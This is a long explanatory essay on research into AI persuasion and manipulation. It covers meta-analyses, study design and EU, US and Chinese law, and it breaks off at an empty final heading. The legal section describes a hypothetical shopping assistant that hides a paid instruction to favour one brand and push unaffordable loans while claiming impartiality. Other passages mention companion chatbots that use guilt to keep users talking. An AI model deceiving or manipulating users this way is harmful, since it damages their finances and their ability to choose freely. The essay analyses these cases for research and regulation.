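Each discipline would study the dental clinic's assistant differently. A political scientist might take an interest only if the clinic's owner used it to campaign for fluoride in the tap water. A psychologist would want to know whether Tom's beliefs about gum disease changed, and why. A marketing researcher would count bookings, while a health researcher would examine Tom's gums a year later. Someone in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, would ask whether Tom trusted the assistant. A machine-learning researcher might not study Tom at all, and instead count how often the model falsely claims that only one appointment is left. A philosopher would ask whether it was acceptable for the assistant to mention his sister's wedding.

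| Discipline | Question | Usual outcome | Usual comparison | Time span | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | Can a chatbot win votes or change policy views? | Ratings of policies and candidates, intended votes | A chat about something neutral | One session, sometimes a later survey | Political science and general science journals |
| Psychology | Why do people change their minds? | Strength of a belief before and after | A neutral chat, or the model arguing the other side | One session to a few months | Psychology and general science journals |
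| Marketing | Does it sell? | Choices, purchases, revenue | A search page, no agent, or sales staff | One visit to a few weeks | Marketing journals, company reports |
| Health research | Do people live more healthily? | Intentions, use of the coach, sometimes exercise or diet | Usual care, or none | Weeks to months | Medical and digital-health journals |
| Human-computer interaction | How do people experience the system? | Trust, attachment, satisfaction | Another version of the system | One session to a few weeks | Conference proceedings |
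| Machine learning | What does the model do under given instructions? | Share of replies with false claims or manipulative tactics | Other models or other instructions | Often no participants | Preprints, conferences, company reports |
| Ethics and law | Which influence is acceptable, and who answers for it? | A definition, an argument, a reading of a statute | Other cases | None | Philosophy journals, law reviews |

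Plenty of studies don't fit these typical patterns. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for instance, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics, as machine-learning researchers do, but also measured beliefs and petition signatures.

The disciplines also explain persuasion with different theories, several of which Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) describe in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds by thinking arguments through or by relying on cues such as the speaker's credentials. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that people react differently once they notice someone trying to persuade them. The theory of planned behaviour traces intentions to a person's attitude, what they think others expect of them, and whether they feel able to act.

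Researchers choose questionnaire items to fit their theory. Those testing the persuasion knowledge model have to ask participants whether they noticed the attempt to persuade them, but researchers using the theory of planned behaviour have no particular reason to ask. If they don't ask, a reviewer can't recover the answer later.

Many publications contain no measurements. Calvaresi and colleagues found that 60% of 92 studies of persuasive technology were purely conceptual. Conceptual work is necessary, since an experimenter can't count manipulative replies without a definition of manipulation. But it leaves reviewers with much less data to combine than they might expect from the number of publications.

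### Twelve estimates of AI against humans

Hölbling and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis to find out whether language models persuade better than people. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Their search of five databases, which ended in May 2025, returned 112 different records. They read 49 of these in full and rejected 38 for their study design, often because there was no valid comparison between AI and human messages. They dropped four more because the papers lacked basic statistics and the researchers didn't supply enough of them when asked.

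That left seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The average hides a good deal of disagreement. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the studies and only a quarter reflects chance. If the 12 estimates count about equally, the published figures allow a rough calculation of how far the true effects differ from study to study:

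- standard error of the average: (0.093 + 0.048) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.036
- standard deviation of the true effects: 0.036 × √12 × √0.76 ≈ 0.11

Most true effects would then lie within about 0.2 standard deviations of zero in either direction. So the result is consistent with AI clearly beating people in some settings and clearly losing to them in others.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether three features of a study could explain how well AI did against humans: the family of model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject. None made a reliable difference by itself, but together they seemed to account for 82% of the differences between studies. In this joint analysis, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations, and better on health than on politics. But GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also did better than their successor GPT-4, which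 is hard to believe.

The researchers warn that the joint analysis may be fitting noise, and their list of studies supports this. All three studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used single messages, while both studies of Claude used conversations. No two of the seven studies have the same combination of model family, format and subject. The analysis therefore fits six coefficients to what are essentially seven study averages, so the fit will be close whatever the real causes are. The benefit of conversation may well be real, since Hackenburg and colleagues found it in a randomised comparison, but this meta-analysis adds little evidence for it.

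The average is also out of date. Five of the 12 estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In later experiments, newer models out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't prove that today's AI is no more persuasive than people, because it covers models that few people still use.

### Broader reviews, different questions

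A broader review can give a different impression. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to work published up to October 2025, concludes that AI systems have frequently matched or exceeded human persuasiveness. This doesn't contradict Hölbling and colleagues. The survey describes what individual studies found and doesn't calculate an average, so repeated successes stand out more. It also includes studies without a human comparison.

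Their search returned 4,783 peer-reviewed articles and 4,171 preprints. They screened the 250 the database ranked most relevant and stopped because good matches had become scarce. They then sorted the suitable studies by five areas of application and six kinds of outcome, from changed beliefs to computer-scored features of the text. Even within health, three of the projects have little in common beyond using a language model to try to influence someone. One team wrote vaccination appeals, another built a phone app that interrupts compulsive phone use, and a third designed a virtual coach that monitors the user's body to guide breathing exercises.

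Noels and colleagues left out systems that influence people without an intention to persuade, which excludes much of the research on flattery and attachment. Search terms narrow reviews further. Hölbling and colleagues searched for titles containing a word such as "persuasion" or "persuade". A search like that misses *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* and most papers about sycophancy, nudging or coaching.

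The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, asked instead whether people believe false content made with AI. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the panel pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, but they had become more sceptical of fake images.

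In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, conclude that policymakers focus too much on deepfakes and too little on text. Giving people information beforehand, such as a reminder that AI systems make mistakes, was the most consistent remedy and lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The effect of labels varied widely, and badly designed ones could backfire.

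The trend towards more believable text is less certain than the remedy, because it comes from comparing older studies with newer ones, which may also have used different topics and participants. Most of the studies tested fixed passages of text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka infer that the danger from chatbots is probably greater, since conversation seems to persuade better. That is plausible, but the panel's figures can't simply be averaged with Hölbling and colleagues', because rating a false passage as credible is different from changing one's mind about a policy.

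### A worked example of a meaningless average

Five experimental results on AI influence show the difficulty. Four appeared in earlier sections, and the last comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), which reports trials with 2,858 people in Britain.

| What changed | Difference | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 16.8 points lower on a 100-point scale | A neutral chat |
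| People who signed a petition | 19.7 percentage points more | A neutral chat |
| People who chose a sponsored book | 38.8 percentage points more | A search page |
| Donation out of a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence more | Professional canvassers |
| Political knowledge | No difference | Searching the internet |

The pence clearly can't go into an average with the rest. But three of the numbers look as if they could:

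(16.8 + 19.7 + 38.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 25.1.

This figure has no unit, because the 16.8 is an average movement along a scale, while the other two numbers are counts of people who did something. A reviewer can convert everything into standard deviations, as Hölbling and colleagues did, but that only removes the difference in units. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, by 0.49 points on a five-point scale and by 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. The change in votes depends on how many people started close to the line between opposing and supporting the proposal. On an issue where most people held firm views, the same shift of 0.36 standard deviations would have changed fewer votes.

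The choice of control group remains a problem even when every study uses the same scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against human persuaders on British policy proposals, the AI's effect was

- 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat
- 8.2 points compared with randomly chosen laypeople
- 4.6 points compared with elite debaters.

The AI was equally persuasive in all three comparisons, and only the opposition changed. If three laboratories had each run one of these comparisons, a reviewer would have averaged the results to 8.6 points, noted that they disagreed, and perhaps looked for the cause in the models or the participants.

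The knowledge trials show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of comparison group. People who discussed political issues with an AI came away believing more true statements and fewer false ones, but people who searched the internet themselves, as many voters would otherwise have done, learned just as much. A government needs the comparison with search to find out whether chatbots leave voters worse informed, and a comparison with people who did neither to find out whether voters can learn anything from chatbots.

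Some researchers use no control group. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is an early version of the study in which Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories. It had no control group because, in earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked with the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief. That is reasonable for conspiracy theories, but it would be riskier for a subject on which people's answers drift, or in the weeks before an election, when opinions may change for other reasons.

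The studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled differ just as much in their outcomes and models. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to sway people's answers to a quiz, and the outcome was how often they complied. In another, people rated how effective vaccination messages written with GPT-3 seemed to them. Hölbling and colleagues caution that such ratings may overstate real persuasion. Timing also matters. The AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points about ten months later, so a pool with more follow-up surveys would make AI look weaker.

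Averages are more useful when the studies resemble each other. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Their own field experiment found an effect of 0.034 on views of basic income. A newspaper could report either number as "the effect of AI on beliefs", although the first is about thirteen times the second.

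### Research that can't keep up

The models would keep changing even if the disciplines agreed on their methods. Valenzuela and Herasimenka observe that research takes years, while new AI systems appear within months. By the time a team has chosen a model, obtained ethical approval, recruited participants and gone through peer review, the company may have withdrawn the model.

Findings about older chatbots may not hold for newer ones. The large British study of 2025 found that the most persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the British study, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. Newer models may contain enough knowledge to supply more facts without making them up. The result concerns one model at one time, so it doesn't show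 that the trade-off has gone, but it is a reason not to assume that the trade-off still holds for current models.

More studies are on the way. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that the number of trials registered in advance in two economics registries rose from just under 1,000 in 2019 to about 1,650 in 2024, with around 900 more in the first half of 2026. These trials cover every subject, but a growing number involve AI. Without more coordination, this growth will produce many precise results about models that people no longer use.

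AI companies could fill some of the gaps because they have their users' conversations. They know how often users ask about politics, how long people stay with a companion and what happens when a new version becomes more flattering. They publish little of this, and outsiders can't check what they do publish. Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant to study what an AI company could observe among its existing users.

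The closer an experiment comes to real manipulation, the stronger the ethical case for forbidding it, as the Reddit study showed. Researchers therefore tell participants that they may encounter persuasion, use invented investment funds, or don't publish the social media posts that participants write. These precautions are right, but each makes the experiment a little less like real manipulation. Criminals and covert campaigns take no such precautions, so the most dangerous uses will probably always have the weakest experimental evidence.

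### Mostly American, mostly paid

All seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled recruited people from paid online survey panels such as Prolific, and most of the participants were American. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe the evidence on AI misinformation as concentrated in the United States and Western Europe. In Google DeepMind's tests, participants in India often responded differently from British and American participants, so results from English-speaking countries may not hold elsewhere.

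Panel members may also differ from other people in the same country. Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation about basic income moved opinion much more among people on Prolific than among voters they had recruited by email. The effect may have been smaller because of the voters themselves, who had been using an assistant for months and answering weekly surveys, or because of some detail of the conversation. But the difference suggests that a panel result may not apply to other people, even when the same team studies the same issue.

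A newer worry is that panel members let a chatbot answer for them. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, examined 712,930 submissions to a research platform by weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Although 68% of these people had used AI on a study at some point, it had helped with only 1% of the submissions. If 1% of the answers in a persuasion experiment were wrong by as much as 50 points, all in the same direction, the average would be off by

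0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points.

That is small compared with an effect of 10 points, but large compared with the effect of personal data in the British study. The platform was high quality, and others may do worse. Half of the assisted submissions involved answers with fixed options or limits, which the platform's AI detector doesn't cover because it was built for open-ended text. Guntuku also found that workers almost always got paid for assisted work, even when the instructions prohibited AI, so little discourages them from using it more often.

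Standards also differ between disciplines. In *Blog posts since my last newsletter (back in May)…*, Jason, a behavioural science blogger, writes that experimental practice in human-computer interaction resembles that of psychology around 2005. That was before a run of failed replications pushed psychologists towards larger samples and analyses announced in advance. This is one critic's impression of a whole field, but such differences matter to a reviewer because a standard meta-analysis weights studies by their precision and ignores how the researchers chose which result to report.

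### Questions that fall between disciplines

Scattered research also leaves gaps. Researchers who study companion chatbots mostly measure loneliness and attachment, while experiments on political persuasion mostly use a chatbot that the participant hasn't used before. Together, these studies don't show whether someone who has confided in a companion for a year would be easier to persuade about an election, which is one of governments' biggest concerns.

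In the field experiment on basic income, covert persuasion moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who hadn't. This is only a hint, because the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.38) and using a general assistant for a month is not much like a friendship. Political scientists and companion researchers could work together to test properly whether a closer relationship with an AI makes people easier to persuade, by adding a few policy questions to a long companion trial.

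Researchers also rediscover old problems. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland published an article on why experiments on attitude change gave different results from surveys of people in ordinary life. The same gap has reappeared in research on chatbots. Many of the chatbot experiments reached the public as measurements of how AI would affect elections, years before anyone tested this in a long field experiment.

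### Living reviews and shared protocols

One way to bring the research together is a living review, which researchers update as new studies appear. In November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a living systematic review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. The average for the nine conspiracy trials comes from this review. Medical researchers already maintain databases of this kind for particular diseases or treatments, and *Topic-specific living databases of clinical trials* surveys the public ones.

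A living review can also be updated when a study is corrected. A conventional review that used the original figures from the 2024 conspiracy trial, which have since been corrected, will keep them unless it is corrected too. The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* describes a proposal for a network of living-review databases at different institutions, partly because fake papers written with AI could soon contaminate ordinary reviews.

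The Observatory covers research on the accuracy of beliefs, so trials that measure only purchases, petition signatures or loneliness seem to fall outside it. Its three founders also ran several of the largest persuasion experiments. They know the field better than almost anyone, but it would help if people with no trials of their own checked which studies they include. Its living review will also need continued funding to stay up to date.

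Other researchers want to standardise the trials themselves. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) draw on practice in software engineering, economics, medicine and psychology. They adopt a long-established framework for checking four things about an experiment: whether its result could be due to chance, whether the treatment caused it, whether the measure captures what it is supposed to, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. They add a fifth principle, which covers transparency and whether others can repeat and check the work.

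By these standards, the big persuasion experiments are good at ruling out chance and establishing cause, because they are large and randomised. They are weaker on measurement, since a rating given minutes after a chat may partly reflect politeness. They are weakest at showing whether the results apply to other people and settings.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions. A standard persuasion task might fix the policy questions, the control group's neutral conversation and the chatbot's instructions. Researchers could then repeat the test whenever a company releases a model, and a change in the result would be much easier to attribute to the model. Chen, Kalla and Le did something close to this when they ran similar experiments in August and November 2025 with a different set of models.

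Velez and colleagues want evaluations to also measure exposure in ordinary use. This would probably improve the evidence more than refining the rating scales, because survey experiments already give a fairly good idea of what effects a conversation can have, while there is very little information about how many people have such conversations.

### In defence of variety

Some of the variety between studies is worth keeping because, as Hölbling and colleagues point out, it also reflects the diversity of real uses. People encounter persuasive AI as voters, patients, customers and lonely teenagers, and studies of a sales agent and an exercise coach should not have to measure the same outcome.

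Variety in research methods also protects against shared mistakes. Suppose every laboratory had paid participants rate a policy, chat for ten minutes and rate it again. If politeness inflated the result by three points, it would do so in every study, and a meta-analysis of fifty such studies would produce the inflated figure with a very narrow confidence interval. Because some researchers measured something unusual, they found that people's actions don't always match their beliefs and that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use.

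Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when their methods differ. Research teams found little benefit from personal data in political persuasion and from memory in companion chatbots. They used different models, outcome measures and time spans, so they are unlikely to have made the same error.

This defence works only if studies overlap enough that we can tell why they disagree. The seven studies in Hölbling and colleagues' pool varied in model, format and subject all at once, so we can learn almost nothing from a disagreement between two of them. Varying one thing on purpose within a single project is more informative. Walter (2026), a dissertation on using AI to reduce political polarisation, compared a depolarising chatbot with a neutral chatbot in one experiment, and with human persuaders and a fixed text in another. Velez and colleagues put a survey experiment inside their field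 experiment, using the same issue and pool of participants, so they could compare the two effects directly and estimate why they differed. If separate teams had run the two experiments, differences between their participants could also have explained the gap.

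## What does the law forbid or require?

EU law bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI. The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI, but its consumer law covers companies that deceive customers, whether or not they use AI, and some states have rules for companion chatbots. China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules on emotional dependence in December 2025. Much of the influence that researchers have measured would probably be legal in all three places, because it either harms each person too little or consists of arguing openly for one side.

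### The European ban, condition by condition

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It covers companies anywhere in the world if people in the EU use their systems' output, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt it from the rules on manipulation.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

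The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

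The European Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as covering manipulation that nobody planned. The ban can apply even if a model picked up manipulative tactics from its training data, or because human raters rewarded them. It doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient about false information that a chatbot produces by mistake, unless the company offers the chatbot for sensitive uses such as health or elections. The ban also protects people who notice the influence but can't resist it, so it is wider than the philosophical definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

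The technique must materially distort people's behaviour or be used with that aim. The Commission takes this to mean a substantial influence. Its test, taken from consumer law, is whether a practice is likely to sway an average member of the group it targets. If a chatbot tailors its messages closely to one person, investigators can consider the effect on that person instead.

The distortion has to come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour. The last condition is demanding, because someone whose travel assistant has a hidden instruction to favour one airline can compare fares carefully and still not know how the assistant might be affecting their choice.

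Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and can fall on someone other than the user. Its severity, duration and reversibility matter, as do the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally don't count, but a heart attack does if a wellness chatbot caused it by pushing someone to exercise without rest or water.

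This last condition leaves many practices outside the ban. Tom's dental clinic could send him a message that exploits his insecurity about his smile before his sister's wedding, and it would still be legal under Article 5 because it leads only to a check-up. A companion app may use a warm, humanlike character to keep people chatting, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The Commission contrasts this with a companion that makes users so dependent that some may become suicidal. The slight sadness that friendlier chatbots caused in the four-week British trial would almost certainly not count as serious harm.

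The Commission also protects what it calls lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people decide for themselves. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users understand and agree to this.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. A regulator must still show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may already be less able to make one.

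The European Commission's examples of exploitation include an AI toy that praises children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Both count because they make use of people's vulnerabilities. An app that disabled people simply can't use doesn't count.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act doesn't list loneliness or grief as vulnerabilities, because anyone can experience them. A companion app that exploits a lonely adult is therefore illegal only if it meets the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a). If the user is a lonely child, Article 5(1)(b) can apply because of the child's age. This distinction is awkward for companion chatbots, since an adult's loneliness may be what makes them persuasive.

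### A shopping assistant with a hidden instruction

Suppose an online shop's assistant introduces itself as an impartial adviser. In the system prompt, the shop has instructed it to favour headphones from a brand that pays the shop commission, and not to disclose this. Customers who follow the advice pay €15 more than an equally good pair would cost. The shop also offers credit, and the assistant follows a second hidden instruction to steer customers towards a loan that many can't afford.

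| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Headphones | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Yes, it lies about being impartial | Yes, for the same reason |
| Material distortion | Probably | Probably |
| Impaired decision | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm | No | Likely |
| Result | Not banned | Probably banned |

A regulator might use evidence like that from the book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in which a chatbot steered people towards sponsored books and few noticed. Because the assistant called itself impartial, the shop could not reasonably defend itself by saying that everyone expects a shop to sell things.

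The headphone recommendation is still a problem under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which doesn't require significant harm. According to the European Commission, authorities only have to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The Court of Justice has ruled that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it deceptively, so the shop could break the directive even if every sentence about the headphones were true. The directive also forbids hiding paid rankings in search results, although a chatbot's recommendation may not count as a search result.

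If the second instruction targeted customers already deep in debt, Article 5(1)(b) would apply instead, and the regulator would have one fewer condition to prove.

The shop can't simply blame the company that made the underlying model. Under the AI Act, a business that puts an AI system into service under its own name counts as the system's provider, even if someone else developed it for the business. A business that breaks the bans could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

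### Eighteen months without enforcement

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only followed on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, now handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These would include ChatGPT and Gemini. The Office also handles AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, including the hypothetical shopping assistant.

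EU countries had until August 2025 to designate those authorities and name a contact point, but by March 2026 the official list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). People can report a suspected breach to the AI Office through an online complaint tool, but only for the systems it supervises.

The Commission has to review the list of bans every year. For the first review, in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials looked through 3,791 AI incidents that a database had collected, mostly from news stories. They picked out about 30% for closer study, of which about two thirds were covered by the bans or similar enough to examine:

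3,791 × 0.30 × ⅔ ≈ 760 incidents.

This number is a poor measure of manipulation because it includes sexual deepfakes and facial recognition. The news summaries were also often too short to judge a case by. Officials concluded that there was too little practical experience to evaluate the bans. They decided to keep monitoring companion chatbots, addictive design and AI scams, and rejected, at least for now, a proposal to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging.

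The review found that the bans on manipulation don't cover apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people, because these apps don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. A separate ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026.

A campaign chatbot may face further duties under the AI Act, which classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. That classification brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to clarify which political uses the high-risk rules cover.

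### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots in the EU to make sure users know, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The July 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

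The duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI covers chatbots, voice assistants, avatars, companion devices and AI agents, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. It doesn't cover simple scripted menus that involve no AI. Companies can skip the notice if the context makes it obvious.

The shopping assistant could comply with Article 50 by opening with "I'm an AI assistant", without mentioning the commission. That disclosure helps people who might otherwise mistake software for a person, like the Reddit users who replied to an invented rape victim. It doesn't help users who already know they are talking to an AI but don't know whose interests it serves, a group that includes most people who open ChatGPT or Claude.

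### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act also requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do this, and regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large cyberattacks. The code defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

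This is much wider than Article 5. A model could pose the risk just by being very good at persuasion, even if everything it wrote was true, and nobody would have to identify a person it had harmed. But the consequence is milder, because the company must test the model and reduce the risk to an acceptable level rather than face a ban.

When companies test their models under the code, they must give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must normally bring in outside evaluators too. The results should also hold outside the laboratory, which is difficult for persuasion because its effects can shrink greatly in ordinary use. A company that ran only survey experiments could seriously overestimate its model's effect on most users. It could also miss the effect on voters who ask for advice the night before an election if it measured only average users.

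Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code more rigorous than existing practice, partly because companies must set their limits before they know the results. It criticises the code for requiring them to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions.

The code also covers few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the code's drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This threshold suits dangers that come only from the largest models, and persuasion isn't clearly one of them, since the large British study got strong results from a model small enough for a laptop.

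According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 29 organisations had signed the code when the AI Office set up a taskforce to help them apply it. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign, although the Act's requirements still apply to it.

The taskforce discussed harmful manipulation at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that members considered how to define realistic test scenarios, which might involve chatbots, other apps or AI content that spreads widely. They also discussed forecasting when models will reach riskier levels of ability, perhaps by combining estimates from several companies. They left the details for later, so months after committing to assess this risk, signatories still had no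 shared idea of what to test.

At the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed using information about how people use the models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. That could be the most useful step on persuasion, because outside researchers mostly can't get this information.

### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

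American rules tend to cover one product or one kind of conduct at a time. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell something or influence a vote if the person behind it intends to mislead people about whether it is artificial. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. Nobody has to show that the bot changed a vote or a purchase, so this law is much easier to apply than Article 5, but it covers only deception about the bot's identity.

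New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law on companion chatbots followed in January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide, requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, and lets people who suffer an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

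Neither state law deals directly with the appeals to guilt or curiosity that some companion apps use to keep people from leaving. An earlier draft of California's bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which can make a product habit-forming, but legislators removed that restriction.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide, whether or not they involve AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. An assistant that claims to be impartial while secretly earning commission fits that description well. As part of an inquiry in September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

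The agency's powers cover commerce, so it can do little about a political campaign's chatbot. More than two dozen states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections, but these mostly concern fake pictures and recordings of candidates. A chatbot that talks a voter out of supporting someone usually doesn't have to use either.

### China's draft on humanlike AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft forbids companies from aiming to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Users would get a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they intended to kill themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation.

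The draft also says that emotional companions must be easy to leave and may not obstruct users who want to stop. This is more direct than the European or American rules in addressing the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to show that delaying users in this way was likely to cause significant harm, whereas the Chinese draft would prohibit the obstruction without proof of likely harm.

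The same draft prohibits content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and China's general rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". Under these rules, companies can't use an AI companion to manipulate people for their own purposes, but the government decides which political views it may express, so a few people could still control what every chatbot says.

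### Small losses, many people

Laws against manipulation usually look for a victim, which is difficult if a system affects millions of people slightly. If two million customers each overpaid €15 for headphones, they would lose

2,000,000 × €15 = €30 million.

The number of people affected counts towards significant harm under the AI Act, but the European Commission also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant. The €30 million would therefore probably fall outside the ban. By contrast, a small harm to many people can be enough under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy on unfair practices. European consumer law can also deal with the headphones, so the gap in Article 5 isn't very serious for purchases.

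It is more serious in politics, where consumer law doesn't apply. In the basic income experiment, the 1-point change that covert persuasion made to a hypothetical vote could have been chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, an investigator would need roughly

16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.01² = 40,000 people

in each of two groups, if opinion was evenly divided. The whole experiment had 3,160 participants. Yet among ten million voters, one percentage point is 100,000 votes.

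Regulators don't always need such an experiment. Article 5 of the AI Act covers systems that aim to distort behaviour as well as those that succeed, and the Commission asks only for a plausible causal link. A secret system prompt telling a chatbot to argue against a candidate would be strong evidence of the aim. It is harder to say what the harm is. A voter who changes their mind hasn't lost money or health, and the Commission mentions damage to society mainly as something that can add to individual harm. Until a court decides such a case, it will be unclear whether Article 5 protects elections from this kind of influence.

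Officials can enforce rules against specific conduct, such as California's bot law or a ban on hidden paid rankings, without proving an effect on millions of people. They have to prove what the company did, and the evidence may be in the company's own files. Such rules therefore fit the evidence on small effects better than rules that require proof of an effect. But they are easy to get round, because a company can switch to a tactic that the law doesn't mention.

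### What free speech protects

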